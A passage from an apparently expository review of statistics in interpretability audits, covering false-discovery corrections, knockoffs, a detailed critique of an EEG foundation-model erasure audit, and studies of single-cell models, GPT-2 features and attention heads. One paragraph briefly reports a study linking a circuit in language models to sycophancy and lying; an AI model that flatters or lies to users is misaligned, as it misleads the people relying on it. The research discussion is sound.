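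The overlap of three lists of features can consist mostly of errors even when each list contains very few. Suppose networks A and B use the same 30 of 63 features, and network C uses 30 entirely different ones, so no feature is common to all three. BH at 5% gives a cut-off of about 0.024 in each panel, and the FDR in each is below 3%. But each of the 30 features that A and B use has a 2.4% chance of passing in C as well, so about 52% of such studies would report at least one shared feature where none exists.

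The remedy is to test the shared claim directly. For one feature and $N$ networks, a partial-conjunction test, which Benjamini and Heller introduced in 2008, takes as its null hypothesis that fewer than $u$ networks use the feature. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, present a version based on Bonferroni's correction:

$$p^{u/N} = (N - u + 1)\; p_{(u)}$$

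where $p_{(u)}$ is the $u$-th smallest of the $N$ p-values. If the formula gives a smaller value for $u$ than for $u - 1$, the larger one applies to both. When $u = N$, the result is simply the largest p-value. Suppose a feature has p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.30 in three networks. The claim that at least one network uses it has a p-value of 0.012, the claim for at least two has 0.04, and the claim for all three has 0.30.

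Requiring all three p-values to be below 0.05 is thus a valid test for a single feature. With 63 features, the audit runs BH on the largest p-value from each. In the example with networks A, B and C, this would reduce the chance of reporting a shared feature from about 52% to at most 5% if the tests are independent.

Dror and colleagues also present a version based on Fisher's method, which combines the p-values by multiplying them. It detects more effects but requires independent tests. In a simulation with 100 true nulls, some of them correlated, the Fisher version found at least one effect 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the Bonferroni version and 94% for counting p-values below 0.05. Tests of different networks on the same items are not independent, so an audit should use the Bonferroni version.

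They then applied these methods to published comparisons of two language-processing systems over several data sets:

| Task | Data sets | p ≤ 0.05 | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, Mate against SpaCy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Parsing, Mate against Redshift | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 23 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentiment across product types | 12 | 10 | 6 | not valid |
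| Word similarity | 12 | 8 | 6 | not valid |

The last two tasks reuse data between comparisons, so the Fisher version can't be used for them. In the second row, five of the seven p-values were between 0.08 and 0.17. None of them is convincing alone, but together they are unlikely if Mate is better on only a few data sets. The Fisher version therefore supports the conclusion that Mate is better on at least five of the seven, but it doesn't identify which ones. To identify them, Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's method, which always accepts at least as many data sets as the Bonferroni version counts.

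### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

All these rules take p-values as input. Knockoffs avoid p-values by pairing every feature with a synthetic one and counting how often the synthetic feature scores higher. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the method to a sparse autoencoder for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

The autoencoder has 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and recorded them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar then generated a knockoff of each feature, a random variable with the same correlations to the other features, without using the labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.

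A logistic regression then predicted the label from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The score of feature $j$ is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the label, the regression is equally likely to favour it or its knockoff. The number of features with scores of $-t$ or less is therefore an estimate of how many useless features score $t$ or more. The method selects all features that score at least $t$, for the smallest $t$ at which

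$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q$$

At $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 of the 512 features. The rule implies that at most 11 features had scores of −0.158 or less. Like BH, the rule also has a minimum. Because the numerator is at least 1, it selects either nothing or at least $1/q$ features, which is 10 here and would be 20 at $q = 0.05$.

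Knockoffs handle correlated features without a PRDS condition, but they require the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution, which fits sparse features poorly because they are zero most of the time (one of the ten highest scorers was active on only 5% of sentences). The 10% limit on false discoveries is therefore approximate. It also applies to the average over repeated studies, so it does not support Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false discoveries.

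Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. This doesn't follow, because a feature may miss the threshold when its effect is weak or when another feature carries the same information. More importantly for an audit, the experiment tests whether a feature helps predict the label without ever editing an activation, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that this does not establish a causal role. A similar selection could in principle compare erasure drops instead of regression weights, but it would need null erasers that are equally likely to cause a larger or a smaller drop than erasing an unused feature does.

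### P-values from the wrong null

False-discovery control cannot correct a p-value computed against the wrong null hypothesis. If every edit to the layer does some damage and each test compares the effect with zero, the Benjamini-Hochberg estimate of $mt$ false findings, for $m$ tests at p-value threshold $t$, is too low.

Suppose that erasing an unused feature lowers accuracy by two standard errors on average. In a panel of 63 unused features, about 40 will have p-values below 0.05 against a null of zero. If the tests are independent, BH at 5% will falsely identify about 33 of the features as used, BY about 12, and Holm's method about 8. Stricter corrections reduce the number of false claims, but they don't fix the mistake of using zero as the null. A larger test set produces more false claims, because the same drop in accuracy then amounts to more standard errors.

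In the part-of-speech comparison by Dror and colleagues, the null hypothesis did not match the question. The aim was to count the languages in which a tagger called MIMICK outperforms a rival, and Holm's method identified six. But in three of them, Tamil, Basque and Indonesian, the rival was more accurate. The p-values evidently came from two-sided tests, which detect a difference in either direction, so the correction supports only the conclusion that the taggers differ in six languages. An audit with two-sided tests could likewise count a feature as used because erasing it improved the score.

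## A 945-cell audit worked through

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* goes through nearly every step described so far and publishes enough numbers for a reader to check many of them. Its main result is that the network uses the feature in 648 of 945 cells, or 68.6%. The correction for multiple tests has little effect on that count, and the choice of null erasers probably has a much larger one.

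### Networks, tasks and features

The three networks, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, are EEG foundation models. They learned by filling in hidden stretches of signal in large collections of unlabelled recordings. Researchers then adapt them to particular tasks, and the audit covers five of these tasks.

| Task | Training rows | Test rows | People in the test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4,891 | 1,211 | 10 | AUROC |
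| Mental stress | 1,343 | 192 | 4 | AUROC |
| Sleep stages | 71,180 | 8,700 | 10 | Macro-F1 |
| Event type (TUSL) | 109 | 105 | Some of 38 | Macro-F1 |
| Seizure detection (Siena) | 29,671 | 14,252 | 2 | AUROC |

A row is a 5 to 30 second stretch of EEG. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each class, then averages those scores. The audit uses published splits of the data. Most of the counts of people come from *CSBrain* (2025) and *CBraMod* (2024), which introduced two of the networks. The 38 is the number of patients in all of TUSL, according to the dataset's documentation, ISIP's *TUH EEG Slowing Corpus* (2024).

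The 63 features fall into six families, which describe the signal's frequency spectrum (16 features), the relations between electrodes (14), how rhythms grow and fade (11), the shape of the waveform (10), its complexity (7) and the coupling between rhythms (5). For 49 of the features, the team computed one value per electrode and summarised the electrodes with six statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, so each of these features has six columns.

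Some of the 63 entries overlap. The list includes both the signal's variance and its standard deviation, and it includes the log ratio of theta to alpha power (two frequency bands) as well as the log of each power. Some entries are fast approximations of the measures they stand for. The sample entropy entry, for example, compares average changes in the signal instead of counting repeated patterns.

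### From 945 cells to 648

Each network has 12 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 200 numbers for each electrode and short stretch of signal. The team averaged these vectors into one activation per row. They fitted ridge probes at each layer with four penalties and kept the best validation score.

A feature counted as encoded if it met four conditions on the validation data. The first two, discussed earlier, were an R² of at least 0.04 and a margin of 0.01 over both null targets. Third, the best layer had to beat the second-best by at least 0.002. Fourth, if a feature had several columns, no single column could supply more than 90% of the total R².

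A feature with an R² of 0.800 at one layer and 0.799 at the next fails the third condition, although a probe reads it very well at both layers. Of the 945 cells, 847 passed all four conditions and 98 failed at least one. Some of the 98 "not encoded" features may therefore be ones that several layers encode about equally.

For the 847 cells that passed, the team erased the feature at its best layer with the cross-covariance projection, the simpler relative of LEACE, and measured the drop in the test score. They classed 648 cells as "representation-causal", their term for used, and the other 199 as encoded only. The 648 are spread over the 15 panels as follows, with 63 features in each:

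| Task | CSBrain | CBraMod | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 37 | 53 | 47 |
| Sleep stages | 47 | 57 | 54 |
| Siena | 42 | 32 | 63 |
| TUSL | 45 | 47 | 42 |
| Mental stress | 6 | 47 | 29 |

Averaging the vectors leaves a gap in the erasure step. Suppose one electrode's vector contains $+y$ along some direction and another's contains $-y$. These cancel in the average, so a probe, an eraser or a residual probe that works on the average will miss the feature, while the next layer can read it from either vector. The paper does not explain how an eraser fitted to the average is used to edit the separate vectors.

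### Which controls can reject a cell

The team ran all the controls, but let only some of them affect the result.

| Check | Requirement | Can it reject a cell? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The four validation conditions | Yes |
| 95% interval for the drop | Lower end above zero | Yes |
| BH within the panel | 5% level | Yes |
| Random-subspace eraser | Does less damage than the real eraser, by any margin | Yes |
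| Shuffled-target eraser | None | No |
| Gaussian-target eraser | None | No |
| Residual probe | R² below a set limit | No |

The interval and the BH p-value both compare the drop with zero, so only the random subspace tests whether the damage is specific to the feature. The audit draws one random subspace per cell and requires only that the real drop be larger than the random one. Even with a perfectly matched null, an unused feature would pass that comparison half the time.

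The random subspace is also a poor match for the real eraser. The team gave the subspace as many dimensions as the feature has columns, but the real eraser may use fewer. A feature with six columns can covary with at most six directions, so this mismatch is either harmless or makes the null slightly too harsh. The mismatch in variance is more serious. Six random directions out of 200 hold 3% of the activation's variance on average, while the cross-covariance projection favours the directions along which activations vary most. The real eraser will therefore usually make the bigger edit, and unused features should then pass more than half the time.

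Of the three null erasers, the shuffled and Gaussian ones match the real eraser better, because they come from the same fitting procedure and are biased in the same direction. However, tests against these two cannot reject any null hypothesis. The main text still cites all three, along with the residual probe, as ruling out other explanations for the drops.

The paper contradicts itself about the residual probe. The appendix that defines the rule excludes it from the decision, but a later summary in the same appendix lists it as a requirement for a representation-causal cell. Even as a requirement, it would be lenient, because it allows a residual R² of up to 35% of the original or 0.02, whichever is higher. For a feature with an original R² of 0.80, the limit is 0.28, seven times the 0.04 threshold for calling a feature encoded. Any feature with an original R² above about 0.11 could pass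 the residual check with a residual R² that still meets that threshold.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 648 findings would survive if the shuffled eraser, the Gaussian eraser or the residual probe counted toward the result. It says its record of failures will list the cells that fail the residual check, but that record covers only the 98 cells that failed the probe and one feature with too little variance.

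### What 128 resamples can show

With 128 bootstrap resamples of the test rows, BH at 5% accepts either none of a panel's 63 features or at least ten, as calculated earlier. For each of the lowest possible p-values, the table gives the number of features that must have a p-value at or below it for BH to accept them.

| Resamples without a drop | p-value | Features BH needs at or below it |
|---|---|---|
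| 0 | 0.008 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 49 |

CSBrain's stress panel nevertheless reports six.

One explanation is that BH ran on fewer than 63 features. Features that fail the probe never reach the erasure step, so they have no p-value unless the team assigned them one. With 38 tests or fewer, the minimum falls to six. This would require at least 25 of the 98 unencoded cells to be in this one panel, and would contradict the paper's description of the correction as covering all 63 features.

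Alternatively, ten or more features passed BH, and at least four of them then failed another condition, most likely the comparison with the random subspace. If exactly ten passed, the interval could not have removed any of them, because each would have shown a drop in all 128 resamples. This panel is unusual because the median erasure slightly improved the score in five of the six families. The paper doesn't report the individual p-values, so readers can't tell which explanation is right or rule out a calculation error.

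In most of the other panels BH has almost no effect. The lower end of a 95% interval is above zero when no more than about 2.5% of the resamples, or three of 128, show no drop. A feature that only just meets this rule has a p-value of 0.031, which BH counts as significant once 40 features have p-values of 0.031 or less. In 11 of the 15 panels at least 42 features passed every condition, so BH could remove almost none of the features that the interval had kept. It could have made a difference in the four panels with 6, 29, 32 and 37 findings.

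BH should behave this way when most p-values in a panel are small, and chance variation between rows is not the main problem here. If all 847 erasures had no effect and the rows were independent, about 26 cells would have p-values of 0.031 or less, but 648 passed. Something lowered the scores in most cells, though it may not have been the loss of the named feature.

### The panel where every feature passed

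In LaBraM's seizure-detection panel, all 63 features passed, including the signal's kurtosis, the phase relations between electrodes in five frequency bands, and a rough measure of fractal dimension. The median drop in AUROC was between 0.021 and 0.030 in each of the six families. We would expect drops this similar if nearly any eraser fitted at these layers lowered AUROC by about 0.025, so they suggest that the network does not use all 63 features.

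In CSBrain's sleep panel, by contrast, the median drop was 0.043 for spectral features, 0.010 for relations between electrodes and 0.005 for coupling between rhythms. If every edit caused the same drop, the medians would not differ this much, although the erasers for spectral features may have removed more variance. Shuffled-target erasers could distinguish the two explanations in both panels, and the team has already run them.

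The Siena training and validation data may also share patients, although the audit describes every split as separating people. According to *CSBrain*, the standard Siena split holds out two patients for testing and divides each of the other 12 patients' rows 8 to 2 between training and validation. The audit's 29,671 training rows and 7,426 validation rows have that ratio. If the audit used this split, a probe could recognise a patient in the validation data and predict that patient's usual value of a feature. The null targets would not reveal this, because they are made by shuffling single rows. The test patients would still be new to the network, so the flaw would affect the "encoded" label and the choice of layer more than the drops.

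### Six features with the same drop

The paper ranks features by their largest drop in any cell. Six tie for first at 0.529, including delta-gamma coupling, relative gamma power and the variance of a slow wavelet component. The paper places five of the six in LaBraM's TUSL panel and describes their drops there as close to the most the score can fall.

LaBraM's intact score on TUSL is 0.700, so a drop of 0.529 leaves 0.171. TUSL has three classes (seizure, slowing and complex background), and ISIP lists 100 ten-second recordings of each. A classifier that gives every row the same label gets an F1 of zero on two classes. If $n$ of the 105 test rows belong to the class it always chooses, its macro-F1 is

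$$\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{2n}{105 + n}$$

which is 0.167 for $n = 35$ and 0.170 for $n = 36$. After these erasures, the network was evidently giving all or nearly all rows the same label.

A collapse like this shows that the edit disabled the classifier. It does not show that the network relies on gamma power more than on a feature with a drop of 0.3, and we cannot infer from the tie whether the six features matter equally. The ranking also mixes two scales. A useless classifier scores about 0.5 on AUROC and about 0.17 on TUSL's macro-F1, so a network that starts at 0.9 can lose at most about 0.4 on AUROC but over 0.7 on macro-F1.

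TUSL also has the least data for fitting an eraser, with 109 training rows for 200-dimensional activations. With so few rows, even an eraser fitted to a real feature will partly act like one fitted to a shuffled target, so measuring the drop after shuffled erasure would be especially useful in this panel.

### Rows and people

The bootstrap treats every row as independent, including consecutive 30-second sleep epochs, which clearly aren't. *CBraMod* explains that experts score an epoch partly from the stages around it, so the networks receive sleep data in sequences of 20 epochs.

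The 8,700 test epochs come from ten people, or 870 each. Suppose the drops for two epochs from the same person have a correlation of only 0.01. The design effect is then 1 + 869 × 0.01, or about 9.7, so the test set carries as much information as about 900 independent epochs, and the true standard errors would be about three times as large as the bootstrap's. With standard errors that large, the median drop of 0.304 for spectral features in CBraMod's sleep panel would probably still be significant, but some of the small drops in CSBrain's panel might not be.

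Two of the datasets include too few people for a test across people to reach significance. The lowest possible p-value under a sign-flip test is 1/16 with the four people in the stress data and 1/4 with the two patients in Siena. These datasets supply 82 and 137 of the 648 findings, or a third in total. Those findings can describe how the networks behave on these six people's recordings, but they provide little evidence about anyone else.

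### Fifty universal candidates

The paper calls a feature a universal candidate if it passes in all three networks on at least two tasks. Fifty of the 63 features qualify. Seven pass in all three networks on only one task, and six do so on none.

With pass rates this high, many features would qualify without real agreement between the networks. If each panel's list were a random selection of the same length, the chance that a feature is on all three lists for sleep staging would be (47/63) × (57/63) × (54/63), or 58%. The same calculation gives 37% for depression, 36% for TUSL, 34% for Siena and 3% for stress. The chance that a feature passes on at least two tasks is then about 56%, or about 35 of the 63 features.

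The audit found 15 more than that, so the lists agree more than random lists would. The excess could arise because the networks use the same features or because the same erasures damage all of them. If the erasers for certain features remove high-variance directions in all three networks, those features will pass together whether or not any network uses them. On Siena, LaBraM's agreement with the other networks is uninformative because its list includes every feature.

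### The 79.3% closure figure

The audit ends by testing whether the confirmed features can stand in for the network. In each panel, the team trained a logistic regression to do the task from those features alone, and another from the same number of columns of random noise. They call the result closure:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{\text{score from features} - \text{score from noise}}{\text{network's score} - \text{score from noise}}$$

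Closure averaged 0.793 over the 15 panels, and the paper concludes that the confirmed features recover 79.3% of the network's advantage.

Noise is an easy baseline to beat because it scores about as well as guessing. The paper's results include two stricter comparisons. One replaces the confirmed features with the same number chosen at random from the 63, which lowers closure by 0.05 to 0.15, so a random selection would still reach 0.64 to 0.74 on average. Most of the 79.3% closure therefore comes from using standard EEG features at all, and only a small part from using the ones the erasures picked out.

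That small part is uncertain. The paper reports the decrease for every panel, but in LaBraM's Siena panel all 63 features are confirmed, so a random 63 of them is the same set and closure cannot change. For that panel, the paper also gives a score of 0.840 for the confirmed features and 0.843 for all features, although the two sets should be identical. Its sensitivity appendix defines the comparison differently, using noise instead of randomly chosen features.

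The other comparison is a baseline that uses only the log power in five frequency bands. The paper reports the baseline's scores but does not convert them to closure. The table gives closure for this baseline and for all 63 features, averaged over the three networks.

| Task | Confirmed features | All 63 features | Five band powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Sleep stages | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
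| Siena | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| TUSL | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Mental stress | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The five band powers do slightly better on average than the confirmed features and beat them in seven of the 15 panels. Only sleep staging clearly benefits from the longer list. Selecting features by erasure also gives no advantage over keeping all 63.

This also undermines the paper's suggestion that 25% to 55% of the networks' advantage on TUSL and stress lies outside the 63 features, or in nonlinear combinations of them, and that these gaps are places to look for new EEG concepts. On TUSL, a linear classifier with five features from the list scores 0.693, against 0.700 for LaBraM. The larger classifiers have up to 328 columns and only 109 training rows, so they probably do worse there because of overfitting rather than missing concepts. CSBrain scores 0.932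 on TUSL, so its gap is real and may reflect something the list lacks. The gap on stress may too, although that test set has only four subjects.

Even high closure would not show that a network uses the features, because a logistic regression and a network can both diagnose depression almost perfectly from different properties of the signal.

### What the audit establishes

The probing results are the most reliable part of the audit. Ridge probes predicted most of the 63 features on held-out rows, and the median R² for spectral features was between 0.70 and 0.85 in every panel, far above what noise could produce. The team also chose each layer without looking at the test data, so searching over layers did not inflate the drops.

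The probing cannot show that training produced the features, because the audit has no comparison with randomly initialised networks, and band power is a simple property of the input that random layers might well preserve. It is also unclear which stage of training would have produced them. The paper describes loading networks already fine-tuned for each task, but an appendix describes keeping the pretrained weights frozen and training only the final classifier. The scores are more consistent with full fine-tuning. *CBraMod* reports that freezing the pretrained weights cut balanced accuracy on a nine-emotion task from 55% to 31%. In the audit, CBraMod's AUROC for depression was 0.987, close to the 0.992 published for the fully fine-tuned network. If the weights did change, the networks may have learned some of the features from the labelled tasks.

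A probe could also predict power in a band such as alpha well from a network that represents the alpha rhythm poorly, because band power includes the smooth background of the EEG spectrum as well as any rhythm on top of it. *Aperiodic and Low Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction Based EEG Foundation Models* used synthetic signals to separate the two and found that reconstruction-based networks favour the background and under-represent the rhythms, especially at high frequencies.

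Deleting the directions that covary with a feature lowered the score on these test rows in at least 648 cells, and the size of the drop differed greatly between networks. On sleep staging, erasing a spectral feature lowered the score by a median of 0.043 for CSBrain, 0.183 for LaBraM and 0.304 for CBraMod, although all three start from almost the same score. Without a better-matched null, these drops could reflect either reliance on the features or general fragility. The 199 encoded-only cells are no stronger as evidence that a network does not use a feature, because the audit includes no positive control to show what size of effect each panel could detect.

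The paper acknowledges several of these limits. Its probe and eraser are linear, and it presents the results as evidence about its simplified eraser rather than about LEACE. It notes that some features are approximations, the list is incomplete, and the findings apply only to these three networks and five tasks. It also warns that a representation-causal feature is not evidence of a biological mechanism and that high closure is not a complete explanation.

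Much of what is missing could be added with little extra computation. The team recorded the shuffled, Gaussian and residual results for each erased cell, so counting the cells that fail these controls should not require rerunning the networks. A bootstrap only rescores existing predictions, so increasing the resamples from 128 to 1,259, or resampling people instead of rows, would add little time to an audit that took one to two days on a single GPU. However, the Siena test set would still need more than two patients.

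## What controls changed in other audits

In most panels of the EEG audit, BH correction could remove almost no findings, and the null erasers that might have removed more did not count towards the result. Several other audits report their findings before and after a correction or a stricter control. Where the effects of both are available, the control usually changed the findings more than the correction did.

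### How few findings BH removed

Two studies outside interpretability give the clearest counts of how many results survived correction. *CacheScope* (2026), on faster image and video generation, made 77 exploratory comparisons. Of these, 62 had p-values below 0.05, and 61 survived BH correction at 5%. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), on programs that score how appealing an image is, had 22 p-values below 0.05 out of 36, and 20 survived.

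*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) is closer to an erasure study. It tests three interventions in each of six language models, on a circuit that it links to both sycophancy and lying. After BH correction, 14 of the 18 p-values are below 0.05. The paper doesn't report how many were below 0.05 before correction, but the other four adjusted values are 0.42 or higher, so their raw values must have been at least 0.35, and the correction didn't change which results were significant.

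These losses are small because so many tests passed. In *CacheScope*, 61 of 77 tests passed, which puts the BH cut-off at about 0.040, so BH could remove only results with p-values between 0.040 and 0.05.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports 37 analyses of scGPT and Geneformer, two networks trained on the gene activity of single cells. The analyses produced 153 entries, 95 of which had p-values, and 63 of those 95 remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction. The published list shows three clear cases of results that lost significance after correction, with p-values of 0.030, 0.031 and 0.032.

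Given the paper's totals, those three results should also have passed. The listed results that passed have p-values of 0.024 or less, so the three would rank 64th to 66th, where the BH thresholds run from 0.0337 to 0.0347. A single run of BH also cannot have produced all the adjusted values, because a raw p-value of 0.068 became 0.124 while a larger one, 0.069, became 0.076.

The choice of family mattered more. Kendiukhov repeated the correction with all 153 entries as one family, and again with one main test from each of 27 analyses. Only 12 of 17 headline inferences stayed the same under all three definitions. It is unclear how BH could handle the 58 entries that have no p-value. Several of the headline inferences are claims of no effect, and BH does not protect against false claims of this kind, because raising the p-values makes a null result easier to obtain.

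### A baseline that overturned a positive result

The main conclusion of that audit came from changing the baseline. Researchers often treat attention between two genes in such a network as a sign that one regulates the other. To test this, Kendiukhov used experiments that turned down one gene at a time and checked whether attention predicts which other genes change their activity.

Across 280 experiments, attention at one layer of Geneformer reached an AUROC of 0.704, far above chance, but the correlation between the two genes' activity reached 0.703. In a run with 151 experiments, the variance of the second gene's activity alone reached 0.881, although it contains no information about the first gene. A classifier given three such single-gene measures scored 0.895, and adding attention changed that by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.000). Attention therefore looks informative compared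 with random guessing but adds nothing to what single genes already predict.

In the same audit, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they recovered known regulatory pairs, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 caused no significant fall in AUROC, whereas switching off 20 random heads lowered it by 0.0071 (p < 10⁻⁸). Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

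That comparison depends heavily on which random heads were drawn. Switching off 50 random heads lowered the AUROC by 0.0002, compared with 0.0021 for the top 50 regulatory heads. In an earlier run, three random sets lowered it by 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.0028. The tiny p-value for the 20 random heads accounts for variation between experiments but not between random sets. The evidence is stronger that the regulatory heads have little effect than that they have less effect than other heads, but the paper acknowledges that it has no decisive positive control.

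### 141 hypotheses under stricter nulls

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) looks for geometric structure in the vectors that scGPT and Geneformer assign to genes. A language-model agent proposed, tested and revised 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds. The paper describes no multiple-comparison correction across these hypotheses, but it uses a series of nulls.

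The weakest null shuffles each coordinate of the gene vectors separately, which destroys their geometry. Another permutes the labels marking which gene pairs have a regulatory relationship. A stricter version permutes those labels only among pairs with similar coexpression and similar numbers of neighbours. Another null rewires the nearest-neighbour graph while keeping each gene's number of neighbours. In the strictest test, the result must exceed the 95th percentile of every null.

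About 40 hypotheses gave at least a positive trend. About 27 of them beat their primary null, and fewer than 15 beat the strictest test. The losses include some of the largest effects in the study:

| Finding | Weaker test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Loops in the arrangement of genes | Significant in 11 of 12 layers for lung, against shuffled coordinates | Significant in 0 of 24 layer tests, against rewired graphs |
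| Diffusion distance predicts regulation | AUROC gain of 0.017, significant in 3 of 3 tissues | Gain of 0.008, significant in 1 of 3, against matched coexpression |
| "Bridge curvature" predicts regulation | Gain of 0.079, positive in 24 of 24 tests | Beats the null in 0 of 6 groups |
| A "finite-state grammar" predicts regulation | Gain of 0.112, positive in 6 of 6 groups | Beats the null in 1 of 6 groups |

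The size of the raw effect did not predict whether a finding survived the null control. The most robust finding came from combining clusters of genes with known activating and repressing relationships, which gained 0.094 over an earlier baseline. Adding more biological annotations raised the gain to 0.134, but whereas every group had beaten the null before, none of the nine did afterward. The null scores had also risen, because the added annotations were partly correlated with what the null preserved.

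The rewiring test scrambles which genes are neighbours, and the real graphs did not stand out from the rewired ones. This suggests that the loops do not depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, and that the number of neighbours per gene may be enough to explain them. Kendiukhov draws the opposite conclusion from the test.

About seven of 141 useless hypotheses would pass a 95th-percentile threshold by chance. The study counts a finding as robust only if it holds in every tissue and under two ways of splitting the data, which should reduce that number. But the agent chose new hypotheses after seeing earlier results on the same data, and the analysis does not adjust for that.

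### One noun phrase in GPT-2 Small

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) asked which internal features distinguish the prompts a model fails from those it gets right. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, 300 incomplete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model completed 239 correctly and failed 61.

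A sparse autoencoder turned each prompt's layer-8 activations into 24,576 features. For each feature, a t-test compared the average on failed prompts with the average on successful ones. With that many tests, up to 1,200 features could pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Holm's method, and 146 features passed. They preferred it to BH because a person then reads each significant feature against its published description, and they wanted few false findings at that stage.

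This reason is sensible because a plausible label can make a chance finding convincing. But Holm's method only guards against chance findings, and the top finding was not a chance result. Feature 17,491, labelled "cryptographic keys", was 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. It responds to the word "keys", and "the keys" was the object being given in 45 of the prompts. GPT-2 Small failed 42 of those 45 prompts and only 19 of the other 255.

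When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the 45 prompts, the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5. Part of that fall must come from the smaller sample, because the subset has only 19 failures. For a feature that varies equally among failures and successes, the two averages had to differ by about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant in the full set and by about 1.6 in the subset. The largest difference in the subset was 1.40, so no such feature could have been significant. The number of features with a difference above 0.8 does not depend on the significance threshold, and it fell less steeply, from 105 to 31. Removing 42 failures and 3 successes at random would show how many features lose significance because of the smaller sample alone.

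The prompts also fall into groups by object. There are only eight objects, and the failures are concentrated in one of them, "keys". A feature that responds to a single object would match the one the model fails on by chance 1 time in 8. A permutation test that reassigns failure rates among the objects would therefore give every "keys" feature a p-value of at least 0.125, whereas the reported values are below 10⁻¹⁰.

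The first interpretation was that the concept of a cryptographic key interferes with the model's handling of names. Three further checks left little support for it:

- Removing the feature's contribution at every position did not help. The model got 2 of the 45 "keys" prompts right, compared with 3 before.
- A classifier that predicts failure from the 768 raw numbers in the activation reached an AUROC of 0.929, about the same as one using the top 100 features (0.927).
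- Over five randomly generated sets of prompts, the model failed between 75% and 93% of the "keys" prompts every time, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set.

The third check is less damaging than it sounds, because the features that ranked first in the other four sets were all near ties with the original top feature. They were among the top five in the original set, with differences of 2.78 to 2.90 standard deviations against its 2.93. The near ties also weaken the first check, because removing one feature leaves several others that mark the same word. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that several features together could still be responsible. Their ablation has no positive control, and the finding that clearly survives is the behavioural one, that the model fails on "the keys".

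### Attention heads that did not carry the operation

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether an attention head that looks responsible for a computation actually carries it. The study covers 18 combinations of model and prompt family. The three language models come from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral series and have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The six prompt families are arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times and, as a control, facts.

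In each cell, Quirke switched off heads one at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. A head's selectivity is this drop minus the largest drop in any other family of prompts. The five most selective heads formed a clean set in 13 cells, also harmed other families noticeably in two more, and failed the criterion in three. The screen gives no p-values, and it picks the top five of many hundreds of heads using 25 prompts per family, so chance should inflate their selectivity scores. In a separate comparison with random sets of heads, the chosen heads were unusual in the cells covered.

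Simple probes identified the prompt family from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy. In many cases, restoring a head's original activation while the model read the prompt repaired most of the damage from switching the head off. By the usual standards, these heads would count as part of the computation.

The transfer test copies a head's activation from a prompt for one operation into a prompt for another. If the head carries the operation, the model's answer should move towards the result of the first operation. One control copies the activation from a prompt for the same operation as the target, in a different form. Other controls match the answer or the size of the edit.

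In Qwen, copying the activation of the leading head for clock times from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. The same-operation control raised it more, by 1.338. The copying transferred the general context of the prompt, and there was no sign that it transferred addition in particular.

Quirke lists eight such tests in detail, from five cells, and none showed a clean transfer. In five of the tests the effect was close to zero or negative, so comparing it with zero would have been enough to reject them. The other three, including the one for clock times, failed only against the matched controls. The full set of transfer controls covered only about 8 of the 15 cells that involve a computation, so the failed transfers do not come from a second round of testing on all 13 clean cells.

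This reversal did not depend on BH. Quirke applies BH within each family of tests only in later experiments, which add a direction to the activations. Quirke also describes the statistical coverage of the head transfers as incomplete. In the later experiments on two-step arithmetic in Qwen, none of 32 answers switched to the other operation in any test, so there was no positive finding to correct. The upper confidence limit for the switch rate was 10.9%, below the 30% Quirke set in advance as an effect worth detecting. The Llama version failed its checks before the edit, and Quirke does not count it as evidence either way.

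In one positive control, a known task vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it could not override an explicit instruction to do something else. Because the transfer tests all required such an override, their failures remove the evidence that these heads carry an operation but do not show that the heads lack one.

### Controls that share more with the feature

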